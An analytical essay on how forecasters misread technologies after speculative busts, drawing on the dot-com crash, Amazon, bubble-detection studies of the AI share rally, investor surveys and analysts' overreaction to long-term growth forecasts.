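# Why forecasters misread technologies after speculative busts

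## What a speculative bust is, and what can be misread after one

New technologies often attract speculation. Investors bid up the shares of the companies that make or use them, new ventures can raise money easily, and sometimes prices then collapse. Afterwards people revise their opinion of the shares and, usually, of the technology as well. Many of those revised opinions were written down at the time, so we can now check how good they were.

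The dot-com crash is the best-known modern case. The Nasdaq Composite, the American share index most heavily weighted towards internet and computer companies, fell 78%, from a close of 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000 to 1,114.11 on 9 October 2002 (Associated Press, 2013). It did not set a new closing record until April 2015 (Fortune, 2015). But in *Traffic Growth and Network Spending*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2002) wrote that the internet "is growing vigorously, but spending isn't". He estimated that the trunk lines of the American internet carried 10,000 to 16,000 terabytes in December 1999 and about 100,000 in October 2002, the month of the Nasdaq's low, which means that traffic roughly doubled every year during the crash.

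A *speculative bust* is a steep, lasting fall in the prices of, and funding for, assets tied to a technology after a boom. Economists define "steep" differently. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) calls a fall of 40% within two years a crash, while *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015) uses a loss of half a market's value, over either one year or five. The Nasdaq's fall meets both definitions. The *trough* is the period after a bust or a disappointment when attention, funding and expectations are low. A technology can enter a trough without a prior crash in share prices.

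*Sentiment* is what investors, the press and experts expect of a technology, as shown in prices, surveys and coverage. *Underlying progress* is measured change in what a technology can do or what it costs, whatever people think of it. *Adoption* is how many people or firms use it, and how much. Strictly speaking, Odlyzko's traffic figures measure adoption. The cost of bandwidth would be one measure of underlying progress. In *Jeff Bezos' 2000 letter to shareholders*, Bezos (2001), the founder of the online retailer Amazon, estimated that the bandwidth a dollar buys was doubling about every nine months. He wrote this in April 2001, when Amazon's shares had fallen more than 80% in a year.

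### Four things a forecast can be about

Someone who said in 2001 that the internet was finished might have meant that the technology would stop improving or getting cheaper, that people would stop adopting it, that nobody would make money from it, or that internet shares would not recover. These outcomes are only loosely related, so each forecast has to be judged separately.

In the American market in 2000, a correct forecast of users or traffic would have been a poor guide to revenue, let alone profit. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, counted around 150 million internet users against about 100 million mobile phones, and far more data on the internet than mobile callers generated. Yet mobile phone companies took in about $49 billion that year, while sellers of internet connections took in under $25 billion. Share prices are harder still to infer from growth in use,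 because they already reflect a forecast of profits. If buyers have paid for a tenfold rise in profits and the rise is threefold, the shares can fall while the business grows.

Ravi Suria's forecast for Amazon, for example, was right on one count and wrong on another. Suria analysed convertible bonds (bonds that the holder can exchange for shares) at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, and on 23 June 2000 he published a 28-page report on the company. According to *Street eyes Amazon's credit* (Richtmyer, 2000), Suria calculated that Amazon had raised 95 cents from investors for every dollar of revenue over the previous 13 quarters. He called its credit "extremely weak and deteriorating" and told investors to avoid the bonds. The shares lost 19% that day and closed at $33.875. In a passage that InternetNews quoted, Suria also wrote that the company's cash would last through the first quarter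 of 2001 at best.

Suria did very well on the share price but was wrong about the business. By February 2001 the shares had touched $13.56, as Reuters (2001) reported, so anyone who sold on the day of his report avoided a further loss of about 60%. But Amazon got through the first quarter of 2001, and at the end of that year it still held about $1 billion in cash and marketable securities (Amazon 2002). In January 2002 it reported its first quarterly profit, $5 million, against a loss of $545 million a year earlier. The shares jumped on the news, but only to $12.59, according to CNN/Money's *Amazon posts a profit* (2002).

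An enthusiast could have made the opposite mistake by buying the shares on the evening of Suria's report in the belief that online shopping was bound to grow. The US Census Bureau series in FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* shows the online share of American retail rising from 0.9% in the second quarter of 2000 to 1.3% in the first quarter of 2002. The buyer would have been right about adoption but would have lost more than half the money by then.

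### Two errors, and how to recognise them

After a bust, a forecaster may be too pessimistic and write off a technology that is still advancing, or too optimistic and expect a recovery that never arrives.

The second error, undue faith in a technology, gets less attention, though telecommunications has many examples. Coffman and Odlyzko named ISDN, a standard for digital telephone lines, and SMDS, a high-speed data service, as technologies that once looked extremely promising but never got beyond a marginal role. They also described how the telephone industry tried several times in the last four decades of the twentieth century to sell people video calls, and how the public stayed indifferent or became hostile. They concluded that video calling did not appeal to people for person-to-person communication. That conclusion is now out of date, because video calls have become ordinary. The executives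 who expected video calling to take off in 1970 or 1990 were still wrong, since it did not do so in any period they were planning for. But undue faith is harder to prove than undue pessimism, because a technology's success shows that its doubters were wrong, while one that has not yet succeeded may still do so later.

For that reason, a statement can count as a misreading only if it is a forecast with a known author and date that predicts something measurable by a stated time, so that it can be compared with what happened. Suria's cash forecast qualifies. Its exact wording matters because people tend to retell old predictions in their own favour. By February 2001 an Amazon spokesman was telling Reuters that Suria had predicted the company would be out of cash by the end of 2000 and had "missed by $1.1 billion". The Lehman report had given the following quarter as its best case, though the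 forecast was wrong on either version.

Bezos's letter of April 2001 contains one forecast that passes this test and one that fails it. He set a goal of a pro forma operating profit (one that leaves out certain costs) in the fourth quarter of 2001, and Amazon met it. He also wrote that some 15% of retail "may ultimately move online". The online share was 1.1% at the time. It first passed 15% in the second quarter of 2020, during the pandemic, then fell back, and has been at 15% or above since the start of 2023. By the third quarter of 2026 it was nearly 18%, according to PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026). Bezos may have been farsighted, but because he wrote "may" and "ultimately", no outcome in 2005 or 2015 could have shown him to be wrong.

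Some forecasters were only slightly off. In July 2001 Coffman and Odlyzko saw reasonable arguments for internet traffic continuing to double each year for the rest of the decade, and they had said in advance that "doubling" meant growth of anywhere from 70% to 150% a year. The later Minnesota estimates, reproduced in Wikipedia's *Internet traffic*, put growth at between 54% and 66% a year from 2000 to 2010. Their forecast was too high, but the error was small by the standards of the period.

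A single wrong forecast is weak evidence about forecasters' judgement. Wall Street analysts expected Amazon to lose 7 cents a share on a pro forma basis in the last quarter of 2001, and the company earned 9 cents. The forecast was too pessimistic, but ordinary error would produce such a miss about as often as general gloom about the internet would. Showing that a bust distorts judgement requires many forecasts that err in the same direction.

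### Survivorship and hindsight

Survivorship bias means drawing lessons only from the technologies that came back, because people have forgotten the others. People still tell the Amazon story because Amazon became one of the largest companies in the world, so the story is open to this objection. Suria argued that a conventional retailer with such cash losses would have folded, and plenty of online retailers with such losses did. Bezos's letter reports that Pets.com and living.com, both of which Amazon had invested in, closed in 2000 once the capital markets stopped financing internet companies. An analyst who had written the same report about Pets.com would have been right about the price and the business, and few people would remember it. Overall, 48% of dot-com companies survived through 2004, according to research by Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller cited in Wikipedia's *Dot-com bubble*.

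A related bias is that histories of speculation start from famous crashes, so they leave out the booms that did not end in one. Goetzmann, who describes bubbles as "booms that went bad", examined what followed booms using data on national stock markets since 1900. He found 460 cases of a market doubling within three years. Five years later, the market had fallen by half or more in about 10% of these cases, compared with about 6% across all periods. It had doubled again in twice as many cases.

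Greenwood and colleagues found a much higher crash rate. They identified 40 occasions since 1928 on which an American industry's shares at least doubled in two years, both outright and relative to the market. In 21 of these, the shares then crashed. The two results are compatible, since a whole national market is more diversified than one industry and Goetzmann uses a stricter definition of a crash. The industry figure is more relevant to technologies, and even by that measure nearly half the booms were not followed by a crash. Health-care shares, for example, doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years. The sample is effectively smaller than 40, because four of the episodes (software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment in the late 1990s) were all part of the dot-com boom.

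Goetzmann's method suggests a remedy. He included markets that wars and revolutions had closed, counting them as near-total losses, and chose not to add more markets by tracing today's exchanges back in time. The equivalent for technologies would be a list of every technology that suffered a bust, compiled before anyone knew which would recover. Without such a list, we cannot work out a base rate (the share of comparable past cases in which something happened) from three or four famous comebacks.

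Hindsight bias distorts how people later judge forecasts. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* describes three forms that psychologists distinguish: people misremember their own predictions, come to think the outcome was inevitable, and come to think anyone could have foreseen it. The effect is moderate in size and reliable. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants put the probability of the actual outcome at about 61% when asked to judge in hindsight and about 50% when asked to judge in foresight. Participants who had already learned the outcome could still lower their estimates when asked to judge as if they had not. This is mildly encouraging, though it is much easier to set aside the answer to a laboratory question than twenty years of experience with the internet.

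Suria's reputation shows how much a verdict on a forecaster depends on when it is made. In June 2001, Fortune's *The Giant Killer* (2001) gave him an honourable mention among Wall Street's best analysts for some of the year's "most prescient calls", although his deadline for Amazon's cash to run out had passed more than two months earlier. With the shares so low, his call on the price made his whole record look better. Today, Amazon's success makes it easy to forget that he was right about the price. Using documents from the time and scoring each claim separately helps prevent both errors.

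### The hype cycle and the available evidence

Many people in business already base their idea of what follows a bust on the hype cycle, a five-phase model from Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology. An *innovation trigger*, such as a breakthrough or an early demonstration, attracts publicity, often before there is a usable product. At the *peak of inflated expectations*, some success stories circulate, along with many failures. Interest then wanes in the *trough of disillusionment*, as trials disappoint and some producers go out of business. On the *slope of enlightenment*, improved products appear and more companies pay for pilot projects, and on the *plateau of productivity*, mainstream adoption takes off. The model has no phase for a technology that never recovers, so someone who takes the curve literally will expect every disappointment to end in a recovery. Researchers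 have tested whether real technologies follow the curve.

Different kinds of evidence on forecasts after busts are useful for different questions. Economic theory can establish whether a crash has to mean bad news about the technology, but not how people react to one. Analysts' forecasts and investor surveys are dated and numerous, which makes them the best material for distinguishing systematic bias from ordinary error, but they concern profits and returns, and only indirectly what a technology can do. Histories of the dot-com crash and of the AI winters (periods of reduced funding for, and interest in, artificial intelligence) make it possible to compare opinion with measured progress in the same years, though only for a handful of cases that were not chosen at random. Solar power, self-driving cars and fuel cells add cases with different outcomes. Dated predictions by AI experts bear most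 directly on AI, though some are about dates still in the future. Past lists of emerging technologies, such as Gartner's, come closest to supplying a base rate because they include technologies that have since been forgotten.

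## How a successful technology can still produce a crash

A share price depends on a forecast of profits over many years, and small changes in that forecast can move it a long way. The simplest version of the arithmetic assumes that a company's dividend grows at the same rate for ever. Then

price = next year's dividend / (required return − growth rate),

where the required return is the yearly return that investors insist on before they will hold the shares. Suppose they require 10% and expect growth of 8%. A share that will pay $1 next year is worth 1/0.02, or $50. If they come to expect growth of 5% instead, it is worth 1/0.05, or $20. The price has fallen by 60%, and everyone still expects the dividend to rise every year. Starting from expected growth of 9%, a cut to about 5.5% would be enough to produce the Nasdaq's fall of 78%.

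No company grows at 8% for ever, but a more realistic example gives much the same answer. Suppose investors expect a company's dividend to grow by 25% a year for ten years and by 4% a year after that. If they cut their forecast for the first ten years to 15% a year, the share price falls by a little over half, even though the dividend would still quadruple over the decade.

The required return matters as much as growth does. If it rises from 10% to 13% while expected growth stays at 8%, the share again drops from $50 to $20, even though nobody has changed their mind about the company. The price alone does not show whether expected growth or the required return changed. This ambiguity also affects any attempt to identify a bubble. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future cash flows cannot justify under a plausible discounting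 model. They repeat the economist Eugene Fama's warning that every test for mispricing is also a test of the analyst's model of expected returns. A share that looks too expensive may be mispriced, or the analyst may have misjudged its growth or its risk.

A crash can still reflect bad news about a technology. If investors learned that computer chips had stopped improving, shares in chip makers would fall. But tougher competition, thinner margins or a higher cost of capital would also lower those shares, and none of these implies that the technology has stalled.

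### A crash caused by success

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) presents a model in which innovative companies' shares crash because the technology is succeeding, even though everyone behaves rationally.

In the model, the economy runs on an old technology when a new one appears. Nobody knows how productive the new one is, and at first it seems as likely to lower productivity as to raise it. Converting the whole economy is costly and irreversible, so investors first let a few small companies try the technology and revise their estimate of the gain as they see how productive those companies are. Later they convert the whole economy if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The threshold is higher if conversion costs more, if the gain is still very uncertain, or if people dislike risk more. With the model's baseline numbers, it is about 4 percentage points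 a year, on top of average productivity of about 12%.

While the experiment is small, uncertainty makes the new companies' shares more valuable. Under the constant-growth formula, a share is worth $35, the average of $20 and $50, if growth is equally likely to be 5% or 8%, but only about $28.60 if growth is certain to be 6.5%. Investors also ask for almost no extra return for bearing this uncertainty, because the new companies are a tiny part of what they own.

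Good news about the technology then affects the price in two ways. It raises the profits that investors expect, which pushes the price up. It also makes it more likely that the whole economy will convert, after which any disappointment with the technology would hit everything investors own. They cannot diversify that risk away, so they require a higher return, which pushes the price down. Soon after the invention, the effect on profits is larger. Close to the decision to convert, the effect on the required return becomes larger, and prices fall even though the news is good.

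On the day of the decision, an economy where the estimated gain is just above the hurdle converts, and one where it is just below does not. The new companies' expected profits are practically the same in both, but with the baseline numbers, their price is roughly 80% lower in the economy that converts. The logarithm of the price is lower by γA²σ², where γ measures aversion to risk, σ² is the remaining uncertainty about the gain, and A increases with the time left for the gain to compound.

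Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of this economy, and the technology succeeded in about 2% of them. In those successes, the ratio of the new companies' market value to their book value rose and then, on average, fell for five years. In a tenth of the successes, the fall took less than 2.6 years. In the failures, the ratio only fell slightly. In the model, then, a boom and crash is a better sign of success than of failure. Investors in the model never expect prices to fall, and on average they earn a fair return, but survivorship bias means that a historian who looks only at the technologies that succeeded will find apparent bubbles repeatedly.

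As evidence, Pástor and Veronesi pointed to the internet. They judged that its large-scale adoption became certain in 2002, the year share prices bottomed out. Between 1997 and 2002, the Nasdaq's volatility tripled and its beta, a measure of how strongly shares move with the market as a whole, doubled. American productivity growth accelerated sharply after 2002. Pástor and Veronesi found a similar pattern in railway shares around 1857.

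In the version of the model described above, the economy decides whether to adopt the technology on a date fixed in advance. Pástor and Veronesi also solved a version in which it can adopt whenever that is best, and reported very similar results. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the original code and found that the results were not similar. When the economy chooses its own date, the new companies' share prices rise steadily until adoption and never crash. Only the ratio of price to book value falls, because investors expect unusually high productivity to return to normal. The original paper had reported only that ratio for this version.

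The fixed date matters because, just before it, a small piece of good news can change the expected date of adoption from "never" to "now", and the required return then rises all at once. If the economy can convert at any time, each piece of good news brings adoption only slightly closer, so the required return rises over years and growing profits outweigh the increase. Gutierrez and Ready tried 16 combinations of the main parameters with free timing and found no crash in any of them. They could produce one only with values they consider implausible.

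They also checked the dot-com data. If good news burst the bubble, profits should have been improving while prices fell. They took the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales and tracked earnings as a share of book equity, using analysts' forecasts and the results the companies later reported. Forecast and reported profitability both fell along with prices.

Gutierrez and Ready's evidence makes it hard to see how the model can explain the dot-com crash. But that evidence concerns profits, and internet traffic kept growing fast while those profits fell. Investors had good reason to mark down the companies, but not because the technology had failed.

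### Perez's installation and deployment

The economist Carlota Perez also expects technologies to flourish after a crash, but for different reasons. In the 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, Perez divides each technological revolution into two long periods separated by a crash. During the installation period, speculative money pays for new infrastructure and far outpaces profits. Wang and Chen describe this phase as financially exuberant and note that it comes before production has fully absorbed the technology's gains. During the deployment period, after the crash, companies and institutions reorganise around what the boom left behind, and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy. Pástor and Veronesi count Perez among the writers who attribute such bubbles to irrational markets.

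Both accounts predict the internet's later success, so that success does not favour either one. They differ about profits. Pástor and Veronesi's account requires profits to be rising as prices fall, while Perez expects the boom's investments to disappoint the people who paid for them. The dot-com evidence on profits favours Perez.

The two accounts also differ about timing. In Perez's account, most of a technology's spread comes after the crash, and online shopping, which grew mostly after 2002, fits that well. But this is weaker evidence for her account than it looks, because Pástor and Veronesi's date of 2002 marks when large-scale adoption became certain, and actual use could still grow a lot after that.

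Average returns offer another test. The industry booms that Greenwood, Shleifer and You studied did not reliably lead to lower average returns, despite the crashes. This is closer to what Pástor and Veronesi would predict than to what we should see if booms were simply collective folly, in which case people who bought into them should do badly on average. The most direct test would compare investors' forecasts with later results, because rational investors should not make errors that are predictable in advance, such as overreacting to news. Perez's scheme is harder to test as a whole, because it rests on five revolutions since the late eighteenth century and the turning point is much easier to identify once the deployment period has arrived.

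In one recent model, a crash does provide information about the technology. *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (2025) models a technology with strong spillovers to other industries, which creates a bubble that rational investors knowingly hold. They know the bubble will end but not when, and it ends when the underlying productivity process changes. A forecaster who accepted this model would be right to lower their productivity forecast after a crash. The model doesn't fit the dot-com crash well, because American productivity accelerated after 2002, but it might fit other crashes.

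### Boom and bust without changing beliefs

Overbuilding can also cause demand to crash, even if nobody revises a forecast. Roman and Bertolotti (2026) showed this in *Toward a new AI winter?* with a model of related technologies that has no share prices or investor beliefs.

The model begins with a single market. Demand grows until it reaches the market's capacity, and falls as supply meets it. Sales attract investment, which later adds to supply, and both investment and supply decay unless renewed. The delay between investment and supply causes a cycle. Strong sales bring in investment, which produces more supply than the remaining demand can absorb. Sales then drop, investment dries up, and demand slowly recovers. The market settles down if investment responds only weakly to sales, but oscillates indefinitely if the response exceeds a critical strength.

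Roman and Bertolotti then link ten such markets in a network in which each technology has five neighbours. A technology's capacity grows when demand for its neighbours exceeds demand for it, much as better chips enlarge the market for software. With strong enough links, the regular cycle turns into irregular booms and busts, and two runs that start almost identically soon diverge. This happens even when investment responds to sales only a fifth as strongly as a single market would need in order to oscillate. The reason is probably that, in the equations, the strength needed is inversely proportional to the size of the market, so a market that keeps growing becomes less stable. The instability also sets in sooner if a few technologies have many links.

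Capacity is the model's nearest equivalent to a technology's underlying potential. It keeps growing through every bust because the equations do not allow it to shrink, so its growth is not evidence that real technologies keep advancing through busts. The model also does not describe a recovery like the internet's, because its booms and busts tend to get larger and demand eventually collapses to zero.

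The model is only loosely tied to real data. Roman and Bertolotti chose its parameters to illustrate possible behaviours and did not fit them to any industry. Their main comparison is visual and uses 6.1 million transactions in non-fungible tokens (digital certificates of ownership traded on blockchains) between 2017 and 2021. They write that the model cannot predict when a new AI winter might come, and they acknowledge that the winter of the 1980s also had intellectual causes that the model leaves out. The model does show that demand can collapse without bad news about the technology if investment responds too strongly to sales.

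### How much of the price was excess?

If part of a boom reflects real technical progress, researchers should be able to subtract that part and see what remains. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this for the dot-com boom and the AI rally.

Chen and colleagues started from a test that central banks use to watch for bubbles. The test looks for stretches in which prices grow explosively, meaning that each rise tends to feed a larger one, and it treats a random walk as normal. They showed that the spread of a major technology can produce explosive prices without a bubble, because investors price in a surge of future dividends before it arrives. In simulated markets with a temporary technology surge and no speculation, the test should have raised a false alarm in 5% of samples. It did so in 93% when applied to prices, and in all of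 them when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends.

To address this, they first estimate how the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq moved with three measures of technology (investment in information technology, productivity and patent grants) during a period they consider free of bubbles. They then use that relationship to predict the index's later values, subtract the predictions from the actual values, and test the remainder.

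For the dot-com boom, they estimated the relationship on data from 1975 to 1990. The actual index stayed close to the predicted one from 1995 to 1997, then began to pull away in about 1998. Explosive growth in the gap between them was concentrated in the last four months before the peak, December 1999 to March 2000. This would mean that technology justified much of the run-up, with a short burst of excess at the end.

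The result is fragile. It is significant only at the 10% level, and it disappears if the estimation period ends in 1988 or 1992 instead of 1990, or if the technology measures are lagged by three or six months.

For the AI rally of 2020 to 2025, the adjusted test used 2006 to 2019 as the estimation period and found no explosive growth in the part of the Nasdaq's level that the technology measures did not explain. On average, the Nasdaq was about 17% below the level those measures predicted. The unadjusted test did not detect a bubble in the Nasdaq in those years either, so there was no bubble finding for the adjustment to overturn. One version of the adjusted test, with a longer list of economic variables, did find evidence of explosive growth at the 10% significance level.

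A deeper difficulty, according to Chen and colleagues, is that a boom can itself raise the technology measures, because companies with expensive shares can more easily pay for equipment and research. In their estimates for the AI period, a 10% rise in investment in information technology raises the predicted index by about 23%, compared with about 4% for the dot-com period. Heavy spending on data centres therefore makes high share prices look justified, even if the spending turns out to be part of the excess. For this reason, they consider a positive result fairly robust to the problem and a negative result much weaker evidence.

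Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, used a related test but corrected a different weakness. Standard methods assume that volatility is constant, so they can mistake a turbulent period for a bubble. Sarkar and Wells allowed volatility to change over time and set separate thresholds for the start and end of a bubble, but they did not adjust for technology.

| Shares | Chen and colleagues, before adjustment | After adjustment | Sarkar and Wells |
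|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq in the dot-com boom | May 1996; November 1999 to March 2000 | December 1999 to March 2000 | April 1995 to September 2000 |
| Nasdaq since 2020 | None | None | None |
| Alphabet | Bubble signal | None | From October 2025, with no end by the close of the data |
| Nvidia | Bubble signal | None | 2023 to 2024 |
| Tesla | Bubble signal | Bubble signal | June 2020 to March 2021 |
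| Apple | None | Bubble signal | None |

The two studies put the length of the dot-com bubble at four months and almost five and a half years. The technology adjustment accounts for little of this gap, because even before making it, Chen and colleagues found only a brief signal in May 1996 and then five months around the peak. Most of the disagreement must come from the design of the tests, including how they divide the data and how strong the evidence must be to count as a bubble. More than 25 years after the crash, statisticians working on the same index still disagree about when its price became excessive.

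The two studies agree about the Nasdaq as a whole during the AI rally but disagree about some of its largest companies. Sarkar and Wells found bubbles under way at Alphabet and Nvidia, and also at the chip makers TSMC and Micron, which Chen and colleagues did not test. Adjusting for fundamentals does seem to matter for Alphabet and Nvidia, since the signals for both vanished once Chen and colleagues subtracted revenue and research spending per share, their measures of fundamentals for individual companies. If Alphabet's shares halved next year, one study would point to the end of a speculative excess and the other to a lower forecast of Alphabet's revenue. Under either interpretation, the fall would not show that its AI models had stopped improving.

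## What investors and analysts believed after crashes

To test whether investors' errors are predictable, researchers need many forecasts gathered in the same way over a long period. Finance has several such series. Some record the returns people expect from shares, and others record the profits stock analysts expect from companies. Nobody asked these respondents what computers or networks would be able to do.

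### Six surveys of investors

Greenwood and Shleifer (2013), in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, assembled six surveys that together cover 1963 to 2011. Three polled private investors, one polled American consumers, and one polled the chief financial officers of large companies. For the sixth, editors read more than 120 investment newsletters and classed each as bullish, bearish or neutral.

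Most of the surveys recorded only the direction of respondents' expectations. The polling company Gallup, for example, asked private investors whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about shares over the next 12 months, and Greenwood and Shleifer subtracted the percentage of pessimists from the percentage of optimists. Between September 1998 and May 2003, Gallup also asked what percentage return people expected. The two measures had a correlation of 0.84, so Greenwood and Shleifer could convert the whole series into expected returns. The converted expectations were highest in January 2000, at 14.3% for the year ahead, two months before the Nasdaq peaked, and lowest in February 2009, at 3.9%, a month before American shares began to recover from the financial crisis.

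Expectations followed prices. On average across the surveys, the market's return over the previous year and its current level together explained about 40% of the variation in expectations. Adding unemployment, interest rates and company earnings growth to the regressions explained almost no additional variation.

Economists can also estimate future returns without surveys. The simplest measure is the ratio of dividends to prices. Shares that are cheap relative to their dividends have tended to do well afterwards. Another measure compares what people consume with what they are used to consuming, on the theory that people who have had to cut back are more afraid of risk and will hold shares only for a higher return. If investors were rational and these measures were right, the survey answers should rise and fall with them, but they mostly moved the opposite way. The Gallup series had a correlation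 of −0.33 with the dividend measure and −0.48 with the consumption measure, and the survey of finance chiefs had a correlation of −0.53 with the consumption measure. A third measure, the ratio of consumption to wealth, had no correlation with three of the surveys, a negative one with two and a positive one with Shiller's survey of private investors.

The respondents were also poor forecasters. For each extra percentage point of return that Gallup's investors expected, shares returned about two points less over the following year, though that estimate is imprecise. If the forecasts had been rational, returns would have been one point higher on average for each extra point expected. Greenwood and Shleifer could reject that for all six surveys.

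Many financial economists distrust survey data, partly because answers depend on how people understand the question. Greenwood and Shleifer replied that people acted on their answers, putting more money into share funds when they reported high expectations. The surveys also agreed with one another fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.43 and a high of 0.77 between private investors and finance chiefs. The answers are therefore hard to dismiss as noise, but wording can still affect them a good deal, as Gallup's polls during the dot-com crash show.

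### Private investors and finance chiefs, 2000 to 2003

Gallup's Index of Investor Optimism combined people's views of their own finances with their views of the national economy. It fell from 178 in January 2000 to 76 in September 2001, according to Jacobe (2002), in *Investor Optimism Hits All-Time Low*. It rose for some months after the attacks of 11 September, a rise Jacobe attributed to a national rally in mood, and then fell to 29 in October 2002, the month of the Nasdaq's low. Four months later it stood at 9, the lowest reading that CNN/Money (2003) reported, and investors named a possible war with Iraq as the biggest threat to the economy. Optimism recovered after share prices rose, and the index averaged 89 in the last quarter of 2003, according to Hanway's *Investor Optimism Surges in the Fourth Quarter*.

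Investors were therefore gloomiest shortly before prices rose strongly. This looks like undue pessimism, but the index is not a forecast of anything measurable, and fear of a war does not show what investors thought about technology.

Gallup's more specific questions show much less gloom. Moore reported in *Investors Still Optimistic About Long-Term Performance of Stock Market* that in July 2002, more than two years after the crash began, private investors expected shares to return 7.3% over the next year. This was about half the January 2000 figure, but investors still expected a gain. Gallup also asked when the Dow Jones index of large American companies would return to 11,000, a level it had last reached in June 2001. About 53% said within two years and 70% within three. The Dow did not close above 11,000 again until January 2006, so the 70% were all too optimistic.

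The answers to one of Gallup's questions seem to contradict the finding that expectations follow prices. In March 2000, the month of the Nasdaq's peak, 43% of investors expected the market to be higher in a year. In July 2002, 56% did. The most likely explanation is that after a large fall more people expect some recovery, but the average gain they expect is smaller. Someone who saw only these answers would conclude that the crash had made investors more hopeful.

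Finance chiefs sharply lowered their short-term forecasts but barely changed their long-term ones. Each quarter, John Graham and Campbell Harvey of Duke University asked them what the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would return over one year and over ten. Graham and Harvey (2001) reported the results in *Expectations of Equity Risk Premia, Volatility and Asymmetry* as a premium, the expected return on shares beyond that on government debt. The one-year premium fell from 3.0% in December 2000 to 0.1% in the survey of 10 September 2001, which included only replies received before the attacks of 11 September. Even the lower forecast was too high, because the S&P 500 fell over the following year.

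*The Equity Risk Premium in 2012* (Graham and Harvey, 2012) gives ten-year forecasts for the whole period. The table shows a selection, in per cent a year. The last column is the premium plus the bond yield.

| Survey | Ten-year premium | Bond yield | Expected return on shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| September 2001 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| March 2002 | 2.9 | 5.3 | 8.2 |
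| September 2002 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| March 2003 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| December 2003 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 8.2 |

Finance chiefs' expected return from shares fell by about three percentage points between June 2000 and March 2003, mostly because bond yields fell. Over the full 2000–2012 series, the ten-year premium they expected tended to be slightly higher after shares had fallen, while the one-year premium tended to be lower. Usually only 5% to 8% of the people surveyed replied, although Graham and Harvey found no sign that this biased the answers. Among these respondents, at least, the crash changed expectations for the next year much more than for the next decade.

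### Analysts' forecasts of long-term growth

Stock analysts forecast profits, which depend more directly on the technology than share prices do. Their long-term growth forecast (LTG) for a company is the yearly growth in earnings they expect over the next three to five years. For each month from December 1981, *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2024) averages analysts' median LTG for each S&P 500 company, weighted by market value. The mean growth forecast in the resulting index was 12.2% a year.

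Shares did badly after periods when analysts' forecasts of long-term growth (LTG) were high. In data to 2015, the level of LTG accounted for about 25% of the variation in the market's return over the following five years, while forecasts of growth in the coming year accounted for only 3%. Near-term forecasts mostly reflect how depressed or inflated current earnings are, and can be very high at the bottom of a slump because profits have so far to climb back. The 25% rests on less independent evidence than the regression's 409 months of data suggest, because 34 years contain only about seven separate five-year periods.

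Bordalo and colleagues also compared the forecasts with later earnings, because poor returns alone do not prove that analysts were wrong about profits. Earnings growth tended to fall short of the new forecast after analysts had raised LTG over the previous year, and tended to be higher relative to the forecast after they had cut it. Analysts had overreacted, revising their forecasts further than the news warranted. After a fairly large upward revision, of one standard deviation, share returns over the next five years were lower by about 19 months' worth of average returns.

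The same pattern appears among individual companies. It remains when Bordalo and colleagues leave out 1998 to 2002 and 2007 to 2009, so the two famous crashes of the period do not explain it. But it does little to predict the error for any one company, because recent revisions and the previous year's forecast explain only 4% of the variation in company-level errors.

Errors were largest for the companies that analysts favoured most. The tenth of companies with the lowest forecasts of long-term growth (LTG) outperformed the tenth with the highest by an average of 5.5% a year. When market-wide LTG was 15.5% instead of its usual 12.2%, the gap widened to 23.5% a year. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that the favoured companies may belong to a "hot" sector, as internet companies did in 1999.

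### Diagnostic expectations

To describe overreaction, Bordalo and colleagues use a model called *diagnostic expectations*, in which people give too much weight to whatever the latest news makes more likely. In its simplest form,

belief = rational forecast + θ × (latest revision to the rational forecast),

where θ measures the strength of the overreaction. If θ is zero, beliefs are rational, and if it is negative, people react too little.

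Suppose new evidence lowers the warranted growth forecast from 12% to 8%, a revision of −4 points. If θ is 0.9, the analyst forecasts 8 + 0.9 × (−4), or 4.4%. The analyst is right that prospects have worsened but cuts the forecast by nearly twice as much as the evidence warrants. If no further news arrives, the next revision is zero and the forecast returns to 8%, a rise that anyone who understood the bias could have predicted. Good news causes the same error in the other direction. If it raised the warranted forecast from 8% to 12%, the analyst would forecast 15.6%.

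The fuller version of the model in the 2024 paper does not imply that people are too pessimistic after every crash. Errors fade gradually in this version, so some of the optimism from a boom can remain when the bad news comes. Suppose half of the earlier error of +3.6 points remains when the warranted forecast falls back from 12% to 8%. The analyst then forecasts 8 − 3.6 + 1.8, or 6.2%, which is 1.8 points too low instead of the 3.6 it would be without the remaining optimism. After a bigger boom, or with milder bad news, the remaining optimism could outweigh the new pessimism, and the analyst would keep cutting the forecast while still expecting too much. Data are therefore needed to determine whether people were too pessimistic after a particular bust.

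### How pessimistic were analysts after the dot-com crash?

Bordalo and colleagues interpret one episode as excess optimism and another as excess pessimism. In 1999 and 2000, analysts' long-term growth forecasts (LTG) and share prices were both very high, and returns were then disappointing. In 2008, LTG and prices both fell sharply, and returns were then high. However, the 2008 example of pessimism comes from a banking crisis, not a technology bust.

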